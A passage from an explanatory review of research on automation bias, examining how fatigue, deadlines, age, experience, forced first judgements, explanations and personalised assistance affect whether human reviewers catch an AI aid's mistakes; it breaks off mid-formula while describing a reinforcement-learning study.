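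The evidence on whether a higher workload makes people rely more on automation is mixed. In a US Army study, aviators complied more with the automation when their workload was higher. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because some advice is hard to verify. In an experiment with younger and older adults, unreliable automation harmed performance only when the workload was low.

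### A night without sleep

Manzey and two colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested the effect of sleep loss in an experiment published in 2011. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system and repaired its faults. Each fault set off an alarm, and an aid offered a diagnosis. For half the students, the aid also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, valve flows and graphs. They had to click to see each reading, which then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers knew what each student had checked.

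Every student worked one session during the day and one between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The researchers warned them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions, then a wrong one near the end of the second. Half the students received the wrong diagnosis at night and half during the day.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
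| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The sleepy students checked more and made fewer commission errors, although the researchers had thought these students might check less to save effort. The seven who went wrong during the day had looked at an average of 61.5% of the necessary readings for that fault, while the nine who caught the error had looked at all of them.

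The extra care at night came with higher self-rated effort and slower responses to a secondary task. Students whose aid also carried out repairs had more trouble at night when they had to go back to working without it.

The main result rests on one wrong diagnosis per student. An exact test on the counts of 7 and 1 gives a *p*-value of about 0.04, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. The participants were also young, had missed only one night of sleep and had clear instructions to check. The researchers suggest that sleepy people may check more only if their workload is otherwise fairly low, because checking helps them stay awake. The result may therefore not apply to a doctor with a full ward on her fourth night shift in a row.

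### Fatigue during a long session

A newer experiment provides contrary evidence. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students do a simulated air traffic control task. The students accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off and watched for conflicts, meaning pairs on course to come too close. An automated aid dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts. For half the students it moved one of the aircraft by itself, and for the other half it only highlighted pairs that might conflict. It did nothing in the remaining six conflicts, so the student had to notice them and step in.

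Every three minutes the task paused, and students rated their fatigue, workload and trust in the aid from 1 to 10. When a student's fatigue was one point above her own average, her odds of resolving a conflict that the aid had missed fell by a factor of 1.40. When her workload was one point above her average, they fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally resolved 70% of these conflicts would resolve about 62% with the higher fatigue rating and 57% with the higher workload rating. Students whose average fatigue was higher than that of others also did slightly worse.

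Rising trust was associated with better performance, by a factor of 1.36, which is surprising if too much trust is the danger. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students may have come to trust the aid more as they learned to predict what it would get right.

The effect of fatigue is less certain than these figures suggest. Fatigue and workload tended to rise together, and the researchers analysed each in a separate model, so some of the apparent effect of fatigue may be due to workload. Among the students whose aid resolved conflicts automatically, fatigue had no significant effect. An earlier experiment by the same group, with the same kind of aid, had found that growing fatigue made the least tired students respond faster, but the new experiment did not reproduce this. The session lasted nearly four hours, including training and breaks, which is long for a laboratory experiment but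 only half a working day.

The tasks in the two experiments also differed. In the Berlin experiment, an alarm signalled every fault, so sleepy students knew when to make an effort and what to check. In the air traffic task, nothing marked the aid's failures, and students had to keep watching for them while doing other work. Tired people may still be able to check a diagnosis but not to keep up a long watch. If so, fatigue would cause more omission errors but not more commission errors. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, but an employer could test it by planting both kinds of error at the start and end of a shift.

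### Ten seconds for each tissue sample

The sleepy students in Berlin took about three extra seconds over each diagnosis, and a strict deadline might have kept them from taking that time. Rosbach and colleagues studied deadlines with 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a real AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

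The estimate matters because a common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below 25%, the test may wrongly come back negative. The researchers therefore counted an answer as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of the 560 judgements with AI (7%), an expert who was right at first ended up wrong, and so was the AI. In 29 others, an expert corrected a wrong answer after the AI gave correct advice.

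| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

When the experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% line, they lost more right answers than they gained, yet their average error fell. For example, if the true value is 26% and an expert moves from 30% to 24%, she ends up on the wrong side of the line but halves her error.

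The 7% is a share of all judgements, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so it may make overreliance look rarer than it was. If the AI was wrong and the expert initially right in, say, 140 of the 560 judgements, the same 38 cases would mean that experts switched to a wrong answer 27% of the time. However, experts who estimate the same image twice will sometimes land on different sides of the cutoff even without advice. The experiment had no second round without AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

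These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, although 19 cases in each condition are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe, since the experts ended up 8.4 points further from the truth. They did not test this difference statistically because they had so few cases, and the spread they report implies a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported the same pattern earlier, but from the same 28 experts, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

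The evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is better. The researchers measured reliance as

distance moved from the first estimate / (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate).

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, which gives a score of 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one (*p* = 0.017).

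However, the measure ignores direction. If the same expert had ended at 10%, moving away from the AI, she would still have scored 0.25. Her second estimate may also be closer to the AI's simply because both describe the same image. The level of about 0.5 therefore probably overstates the AI's influence. The rise under time pressure is harder to explain in these ways, though hurried estimates may also be more erratic.

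The hurried experts may also have been sensible to rely more on the AI. The deadline added 1.7 points to the average error without AI and only 0.5 points with it. The difference between these increases was not significant, but the results don't suggest that hurried experts would have done better to ignore the AI. Other research disagrees on whether deadlines increase or decrease reliance. Romeo and Conti's review, like the pathology experiment, suggests that they increase it, but Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. They also point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, and that a ten-second countdown may affect them differently.

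### Which pathologists relied less

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. In the fitted model, someone with more than 15 years of practice scored about 0.18 lower on the reliance measure than someone with less than five. Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years, so the comparison is mostly between experts with more experience than that. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied less on the AI, but this effect was small and borderline (*p* = 0.050).

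Neither finding shows that these experts were better reviewers, because the measure counts right and wrong advice alike.

Experts who felt more confident after seeing the AI's estimate relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence may increase reliance. But the experts rated their confidence as they submitted their final answers, so agreeing with the AI could just as plausibly have made them more confident.

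### Older and younger adults

Researchers often describe older adults as more prone to depend on automation when it is wrong. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* presents this as the general pattern, citing Ho and colleagues (2005) among others. The usual explanation is that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, tends to decline with age. A person with less working memory may fail to recognise and diagnose the automation's errors, find it harder to use several past failures to update her estimate of the system's reliability, or struggle to think of an alternative response even when she notices a failure.

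The study's results fit the second of these ideas. Older and younger adults did not differ in their overall trust in self-driving vehicles, but younger adults lost more trust after failures. Other experiments, however, suggest that trust is a poor guide to differences in behaviour between age groups. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a Georgia Tech thesis, found that age had no effect on trust in a decision aid, but that reliance differed significantly between age groups, which it attributed to differences in perceived workload. Pak (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, found that making an aid slightly human-like mainly changed younger adults' trust but affected how much both groups depended on it.

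Several experiments found no clear difference in behaviour between older and younger adults. Other Georgia Tech researchers studied how costs affect reliance on an aid and found that the two groups did not differ significantly. Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, varied how much a task demanded of working memory and found no significant difference in complacency between the age groups. In a flight simulation by Vincenzi and Mouloua, participants steered and managed fuel while checking that an automated monitoring system was working. Both age groups were worse at detecting its failures when it was highly reliable. These experiments could have missed a modest effect of age, but a large and general one should have shown up more consistently.

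A more direct test also gave the working-memory explanation little support. Researchers at Clemson University measured the working memory of older adults who used aids that automated different amounts of a task. Those with better working memory performed better when the automation was correct, but all of them performed poorly when it was wrong. A memory test would therefore have identified who made the best use of good advice, but not who handled bad advice well, which matters most in a reviewer. The failures may have been so hard to handle that nobody did well enough for differences to appear.

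### Why an age rule would have little support

An employer who wanted to bar people over 60 from reviewing an AI's output on their own would need evidence that age itself matters. Comparing a younger group with an older one cannot provide this, because the groups also differ in education, health and how long they have used computers. Computer experience is a particular problem in earlier studies. Someone who is 65 in 2026 was 43 when the Georgia Tech thesis appeared, and has probably used computers for much longer than its older participants had.

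Experience further complicates the comparison, because older people in a profession tend to be more experienced, while laboratory volunteers are usually all new to the task. In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants tended to rely less on the AI, and in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong advice. An age limit could therefore remove the experienced reviewers an employer most wants to keep.

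Studies outside the ageing literature do not support a limit either. In Beck and colleagues' study, older annotators accepted fewer wrong suggestions than younger ones, and among the Greek teachers, the AI label significantly increased deference to harsh grades only in the younger group. Neither study was designed to isolate age, but both are closer to ordinary review work than a flight simulation is.

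Even if older reviewers did catch fewer errors on average, age would be a crude way to choose reviewers. If younger reviewers caught 70% of errors on average and older ones 65%, and catch rates within each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a randomly chosen older reviewer would be better than a randomly chosen younger one about 41% of the time.

If people overlook an aid's failures because they cannot keep earlier ones in mind, the screen could list the aid's recent mistakes on similar cases. An employer could provide this list without knowing anyone's age, and it might help a tired 30-year-old as much as a rested 65-year-old. The employer could check by comparing how often each catches the aid's mistakes with and without the list.

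## Heart-sound diagnosis: whether forced first judgements and explanations help every reviewer

An employer could show every reviewer a list of the aid's recent mistakes. It could also use cognitive forcing for everyone, a design that makes people think before they can use the AI's answer. In its simplest form, the reviewer records her own judgement, then sees the AI's, and may change her mind. As with the mammogram prompts, this should make wrong advice less likely to mislead her.

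In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 48 German-speaking physicians, who listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before each recording. The others listened first, gave a verdict and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's verdict and could listen again and revise their own.

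The researchers told reviewers in the instructions that the AI was 96% accurate, but edited its verdicts to imitate a failing system. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the graph of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The physicians resisted some of the wrong advice, since following it every time would have given 0% in the last block. But in the last three blocks, average accuracy with the AI was lower than the judge-first group's accuracy before it saw the AI's verdicts. Only six physicians mentioned the breakdown unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 of the 48 said it had become less reliable (ten who saw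 the AI first and eight who judged first).

### What the last block shows about individual physicians

The AI was always wrong in the last block, and there were only two possible verdicts, so physicians were right exactly when they rejected the AI's verdict, and their accuracy is also their catch rate. It was 64.6% among physicians who saw the AI first and 52.1% among those who judged first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks (*p* = 0.037), but the 12.5-point gap in the last block alone has a standard error of about 7 points (*p* ≈ 0.09). Judging first did not help in this trial, but the evidence that it did harm is weak.

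The physicians differed widely in how often they caught the AI's errors. In the first block, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points. Chance alone would produce about 12 points over ten recordings if they were all equally good, so a hospital that had tested them with a working AI could not have told them apart. In the last block, the standard deviation was 25.3 points, while chance alone would produce only about 16. The excess implies that true catch rates varied with a standard deviation of about 20 points. A physician one standard deviation below the average would catch about 38% of the AI's errors, and a physician one standard deviation above it would catch about 78%.

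Their professional experience does not seem to explain the spread. The 48 "physicians" were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 more experienced doctors, and adjusting for experience or self-rated skill did not change the results. But this adjustment does not show whether judging first helped people at one level of training and hindered those at another, and 11 experienced doctors split between two groups were too few to test that reliably.

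Many physicians gave up correct verdicts to defer to the AI, which was reasonable if they believed the instructions. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right. The AI is right and she is wrong in 0.96 × 0.25, or 24%, of all cases, while she is right and the AI is wrong in 0.04 × 0.75, or 3%. So when they disagree, the odds are eight to one in favour of the AI.

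She should have been able to tell that something was wrong from how often she and the AI disagreed. She would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on 27% of recordings, but with one that is always wrong on 75%. Physicians who judged first were in the best position to notice this, but Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they blamed themselves instead. Their confidence in their unaided verdicts fell over the four blocks, although their accuracy did not fall significantly. Across both groups, trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

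A real malfunction might be subtler or come and go, and a physician at the bedside would know more about the patient. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the decline.

### An experiment in which forcing reduced overreliance

The case for cognitive forcing owes much to an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals. For each meal, the worker had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

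Two designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. Three others used cognitive forcing, which made workers choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
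| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those meals without any AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which was more often than it was wrong. Results did not differ significantly between the three forcing designs, so the experiment does not particularly support having people judge first over simply making them wait.

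Buçinca and colleagues also split the workers at the median score on a short questionnaire about need for cognition. In each cell, the first figure is for the designs that showed everything at once and the second is for cognitive forcing.

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
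| Chose the right ingredient and the best replacement | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

They conclude that forcing a first judgement mainly benefits people who enjoy thinking, and could widen the gap between them and others. Both groups clearly improved on the second measure. On the first and third, the improvement was statistically significant only in the high group, but this does not show that the two groups improved by different amounts. Their gains differ by 7, 4 and 6 percentage points across the three measures, and judging by the published standard errors, all three differences could be due to chance.

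Without forcing, people with a high need for cognition accepted the AI's wrong ingredient far more often than people with a low need for cognition, though they still did better at the task overall. The low group more often chose a different wrong ingredient, so they may have followed the AI less because they paid less attention to it. An employer who selected high scorers on the questionnaire, expecting them to resist wrong advice, would have chosen the group that accepted it more often.

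Later research has not settled the role of need for cognition. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on loan applications, most of them with an AI's help. They found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with a high and a low need for cognition. They did not use cognitive forcing, which may bring out the difference. They also cite experiments in which need for cognition made no difference even when people had to ask for an explanation or the task was very hard.

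### Why forcing worked for meals and not for heart sounds

Neither experiment found that forcing people to make a first judgement improved overall accuracy, but their results differ on whether it helps people when the AI is wrong.

A likely reason is that the AI was easier to check in the meal task, where the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised. Someone who had already noticed rice on the plate could see that the list left it out. A physician who hears a murmur in a recording that the AI calls normal can replay the sound and look at the graphs, but nothing in the AI's verdict shows what it missed. Making people judge first may help only when the AI's output lets them spot its mistakes. Cau and Spano cite warnings from other studies that an apparent gain from judging first may only reflect closer agreement with the AI, including when it is wrong. This would happen if people revised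 their judgements without being able to check the AI's.

The meal experiment also pooled three kinds of forcing and used an AI whose error rate stayed at 25%. The physicians were promised 96% accuracy from a system that started well and then failed completely. The difference between professionals and laypeople probably matters less. DHInsights, a health-technology site, reports experiments in which doctors were no better than laypeople at spotting an AI's errors in classifying patients.

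An experiment could separate these explanations by giving half the physicians only the AI's verdict and the other half the verdict plus the section of the recording the AI based it on. If being able to check the verdict matters, judging first should help only the second group.

### Explanations and wrong advice

An explanation could supply the missing evidence, but it can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Inaccurate advice lowered diagnostic accuracy whatever its label. Radiologists who were sceptical of AI could therefore still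 be misled by inaccurate advice, much as the teachers who doubted AI let its harsh grades stand.

It is also hard to decide how much help reviewers should get based on their expertise. Junior doctors may gain most from right advice and lose most from wrong advice, as *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) also argues. If so, their inexperience is a reason both to give them more advice and to slow them down before they accept it. In that study, emergency medicine specialists also improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors may need the help too.

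In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a systematically biased AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were 61.7% accurate with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% accurate with explanations added, which was not a significant improvement.

The kind of explanation may matter more. Cau and Spano compared four kinds in their loan experiment, including counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the AI to reach the opposite decision. People found counterfactual explanations harder to understand but were more accurate with them. In the meal experiment, people likewise did best on the cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. Tailoring the design by letting each reviewer choose the one she prefers would therefore be risky.

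A language model often gives its answer and explanation together in fluent text. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such text conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. A 2025 trial in Pakistan does show that wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors who know about the danger. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians could choose whether to consult the model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six cases. Those whose ChatGPT advice was free of errors scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

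If the whole loss came from those three cases, it was about 23 points per case. AI-Rx concludes that training does not prevent automation bias, and trained physicians did still make mistakes. But every participant had the training, so the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it. The trial also did not compare advice with and without the model's reasoning.

### Whether to match explanations to people

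If one explanation does not suit everybody, an AI system could adjust its explanations to each person's traits. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, looked for traits that would justify this. Their 149 online participants checked an AI that labelled internet comments as toxic or non-toxic and highlighted the words that most influenced each label. The researchers recorded participants' age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits, and examined how these related to their trust in the AI, their engagement with the task, and their perceived and actual understanding of the system.

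Only age and openness to new ideas clearly mattered, and only for actual understanding, which the researchers measured with a 15-point test. Someone 20 years older scored about 1.1 points lower on average, and more open people also scored slightly lower. Age and all five personality traits together explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues suspect that their ten-question personality test measured openness poorly. They conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and warn that personalised explanations could be a "rabbit hole".

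Their results are weaker evidence against tailoring than this suggests. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the study shows who understood it best but not whether anyone would have done better with another kind. Older people might understand every design less well, and the best design would then be the same for all ages. Two groups that understand one explanation equally well might still benefit from different alternatives. The study also did not measure need for cognition.

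*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the right comparison, with and without explanations, although it studied learning rather than the checking of an AI's output. Students used a tutoring program that gave them hints about an algorithm, and some could press a button to see why the program had chosen a hint. On average, the 24 students who opened explanations learned about as much as the 17 who had none.

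But the effect seemed to depend on conscientiousness, a personality trait that covers self-discipline and organisation. With explanations, less conscientious students learned more, while more conscientious students learned less (*p* = 0.035). Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, and poor readers found them more confusing. Students with a high need for cognition spent longer looking at the explanations. Conati and colleagues take these results as support for tailoring explanations to individual students.

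However, the researchers tested 11 characteristics and corrected for the number of outcomes but not the number of characteristics. If none of the 11 changed how explanations affected learning, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43% chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05. The finding on conscientiousness therefore needs a second study before anyone relies on it.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, tailored the program to students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. The tailored version opened the first page of the explanation with the hint, and prompted students to reconsider if they closed the explanation within 27 seconds. Students who used this version looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for those who used the original.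 They also made 70% of the possible improvement between tests before and after the session, compared with 20% for the others.

The effect is very large for such a small change to the program, and it comes from fewer than 40 students. Part of it may reflect an unusually weak comparison group, because students who got no explanations in the earlier study made 45% of the possible improvement. More importantly, Bahel and colleagues recruited only students low in both traits, so opening the explanation automatically might help everyone, in which case there would be no reason to tailor it.

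### When tailoring would beat one good design

Tailoring the design to reviewers' traits can help only if the best design differs between groups. If cognitive forcing helps one group by 21 points and another by 17, as it did for choosing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, both groups should get it. The unequal gain matters for fairness, but it doesn't justify giving the groups different screens unless forcing takes one group much more time or makes it reject correct advice much more often.

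Suppose instead that judging first raises the catch rate by 10 points for half the reviewers and lowers it by 4 points for the other half. An employer uses a questionnaire to decide who must judge first.

| Who must judge first | Average change in catch rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Everybody | +3.0 points |
| Those who benefit, with a perfect questionnaire | +5.0 points |
| Those the questionnaire picks, if it is right 75% of the time | +3.3 points |
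| Those the questionnaire picks, if it is right 61% of the time | +2.3 points |

The questionnaire must classify about 71% of reviewers correctly to do better than making everybody judge first. By the formula used earlier for trust scores, this requires a correlation of about 0.62 between the questionnaire and how much each person benefits from judging first. The correlation of 0.35 between trust and accepting wrong advice would give only 61%, and no trait in these experiments has come close to 0.62. Tailoring would look better if judging first did more harm to the second group or took much of their time.

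Detecting such a difference between groups also takes a larger sample. When researchers split a sample in half by a trait and compare the effect of a design in the two halves, the standard error of that comparison is twice that of the overall effect. They therefore need four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the overall effect, and 16 times as many to detect one half as large. The heart-sound trial, which had 48 physicians, would need 192 in the first case and 768 in the second.

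Instead of using the questionnaire, an employer could test each reviewer on both designs with probe questions, but this would take many questions. For a reviewer who catches about 70% of errors, 100 planted errors under each design would give a standard error of about 6.5 points for the difference between the designs, so a true advantage of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Software that switches the type of help during a task would have to learn from far fewer errors, unless it can use other signs of how much the reviewer relies on it.

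## Adapting AI assistance to how much each person relies on it

Software can measure how much reviewers rely on AI by recording whether they follow its wrong advice, and could then adjust the help it gives each of them. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues tried this in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), with only two deliberate errors in the AI's advice per person.

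Their online participants played doctors treating fictional aliens. Each alien was a logic puzzle, with a list of symptoms and rules for working out which medicine to give. Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could, and a second timer showed a suggested limit of one minute per alien. The best medicine scored 1 point, and a second-best one, which treated fewer symptoms, scored half a point. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70.

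The AI's recommendation came with a short explanation and appeared either immediately or after participants had given their own answer (a simple form of cognitive forcing). On some puzzles, participants got no advice. Swaroop and colleagues counted how often each participant gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best, and called the half who did so most often "overreliers".

### A policy for each group

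Someone who checks the AI's advice can benefit even from a wrong recommendation, because ruling it out is quick and solves part of the puzzle, but someone who follows advice without checking would do better not to see it. To turn this idea into a policy, Swaroop and colleagues used data from earlier experiments with the same kind of puzzle. For each situation, they chose the type of help people had been most accurate with, or the faster type if accuracy was similar.

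| AI's recommendation | Puzzle | Overreliers | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Easy | Advice at once | Advice after own answer |
| Certain | Hard | Advice at once | Advice at once |
| Uncertain | Easy | No advice | Advice at once |
| Uncertain | Hard | No advice | Advice at once |

The researchers used "uncertain" in an unusual way. They treated the AI as uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong, and as certain whenever it was best or second-best. The policy for overreliers therefore hid every wrong recommendation and showed all the others, but no real AI can identify its own errors this reliably.

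### What two probe questions can predict

To classify people quickly, Swaroop and colleagues used probe questions, each with a deliberately wrong recommendation. In their first study, 147 participants got a probe on the third puzzle and on every fourth puzzle after that, for the first ten minutes. Easy puzzles worked better as probes than hard ones, probably because even careful people may follow advice on a hard puzzle. The best probes were easy puzzles that showed the advice after participants had given their own answer. Two of these probes, which took about six minutes to reach, put people in the correct half 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding response times or personality scores did not improve accuracy.

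However, participants' responses to the probes seem to have been part of the outcome that the probes were used to predict. The paper's introduction describes the 92% as a prediction of overreliance on later puzzles, but its methods section defines overreliers by their behaviour over the whole first half of the session, when the probes took place. At the pace participants worked, they probably saw about six wrong or second-best recommendations in that half, and roughly three of those were probes.

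This overlap could make the first two recommendations look predictive even if people did not differ at all. Suppose everyone follows each of the six recommendations with a probability of 50%. Some people will still follow more of them by chance, and the researchers would call these people overreliers. Classifying people by their responses to the first two recommendations would then put about 66% of them in the "right" half, although those responses do not predict anyone's future behaviour.

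The overlap therefore cannot explain all of the 92%. But that figure seems to come only from the people who had one type of probe, about a quarter of the sample, and the researchers picked that type because it did best. If 34 of 37 people were classified correctly, the true rate could be anywhere from 78% to 98%.

The group's earlier experiments are a better guide to how stable overreliance is. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) classified people as overreliers or not in the first half of a session, and again in the second half. The published test statistics imply that 67% to 71% of people got the same classification both times. If ten minutes of behaviour predicts the next ten minutes only this well, two probes can't predict overreliance with 92% accuracy.

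The conditions of the test matter too. In one of these experiments, participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without a timer. Among those who started with a timer, behaviour in the first shift predicted whether they would overrely in later shifts. It did not among those who started without one, but that group had only 41 people, so the analysis could have missed a moderate link. An employer should still test reviewers under the time pressure they normally face.

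Questionnaires did not reliably identify overreliers. In the first probe study, overreliers scored lower on need for cognition and on openness. In the second study, neither difference was significant, but overreliers scored lower on open-minded thinking and neuroticism, and higher on agreeableness. The groups differed more consistently in how they described the work. Overreliers reported less effort and less sense of choice in both studies.

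### Did personalised help improve accuracy?

The second study had 526 participants, who all began with a random mix of the three types of help. After the second probe, the software classified each person and then followed one of four policies, chosen at random, for the rest of the session. The table shows people's average score minus the AI's.

| Policy after two probes | Overreliers | Other people | Everyone |
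|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| The policy meant for the other group | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Advice at once on every puzzle | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Random mix | −0.10 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Overreliers were significantly more accurate with the personalised policy than with any of the others. Their accuracy was 0.06 higher than when they got advice immediately on every puzzle, which is equivalent to giving six more aliens in every hundred the best medicine instead of a wrong one. The policies made no significant difference to the accuracy of other people or of the whole sample.

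These results support hiding wrong advice from overreliers, but they do not support giving the two groups different policies. The other group scored +0.08 with the overreliers' policy and only +0.05 with its own. Giving everyone the overreliers' policy would therefore have averaged about +0.06, compared with +0.04 for the personalised policy, and taken about 36 seconds per puzzle instead of 42. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the study gives no reason to classify people if the software can already identify which recommendations to hide.

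### How early help changes later reliance

People who were not overreliers took longer per puzzle with the policy meant for them (51 seconds) than with the one meant for overreliers (40 seconds), which Swaroop and colleagues had not expected. They looked for an explanation in how these people used the advice. Someone who only checks whether a recommended medicine is allowed will reject wrong recommendations but accept second-best ones. In the first study, people who were not overreliers seemed to do this. After ten minutes of mixed help, they accepted 58% of second-best recommendations and 22% of wrong ones, whichever policy came next.

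In the second study, the policy changed after about six minutes. People who stayed on the random mix accepted 18% of wrong recommendations, but those who switched to the personalised policy accepted 41%. Some of them checked the advice, some followed it right or wrong, and some ignored it and slowly solved the puzzles themselves. Those who got the overreliers' policy relied heavily on the advice, which was safe because they never saw a wrong recommendation. They also rated the AI more helpful than people on any other policy did.

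Swaroop and colleagues conclude that people learn a way of using AI early on and then keep it. Timing may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap between 18% and 41%, because the random mix showed about half of its wrong recommendations only after the person had given their own answer, while the personalised policy always showed them immediately. But people in the first study accepted only 22% of wrong recommendations under the same personalised policy, after a longer period of mixed help. This favours the researchers' explanation, although the comparison is between two separate studies.

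If they are right, a reviewer's overreliance partly depends on the help she has already had. Software that adapts to her overreliance would therefore also change it, and an employer would have to repeat the probes after every change of policy. Withholding advice may also increase overreliance. In the earlier experiments, among people without time pressure, those who got immediate advice on only some puzzles followed wrong advice more than those who always got immediate advice.

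### Learning a policy by reinforcement

Swaroop and colleagues designed their policy largely by hand. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had software learn one from data. The work has since appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*, according to Harvard's engineering school. Participants read about a fictional person, such as a cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight, and chose the better of two sets of exercises for that person. A simulated AI was right on about three-quarters of the questions.

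In reinforcement learning, software learns which action to take in each situation, or state, from the rewards that follow. Buçinca and colleagues described each state by five facts:

- whether the person's need for cognition was high or low
- which of four concepts decided the question, such as safety or the person's goal
- whether the AI was right
- how well the person had done so far on that concept
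- how well she had done on three opening questions without help

Each fact except the concept had two possible values, so there were 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 64, states. The software could take four actions. It could show nothing, show only an explanation, show a recommendation with an explanation, or offer these behind a button. The reward was

*r* = (1 − λ) × *p* + λ × *d*,

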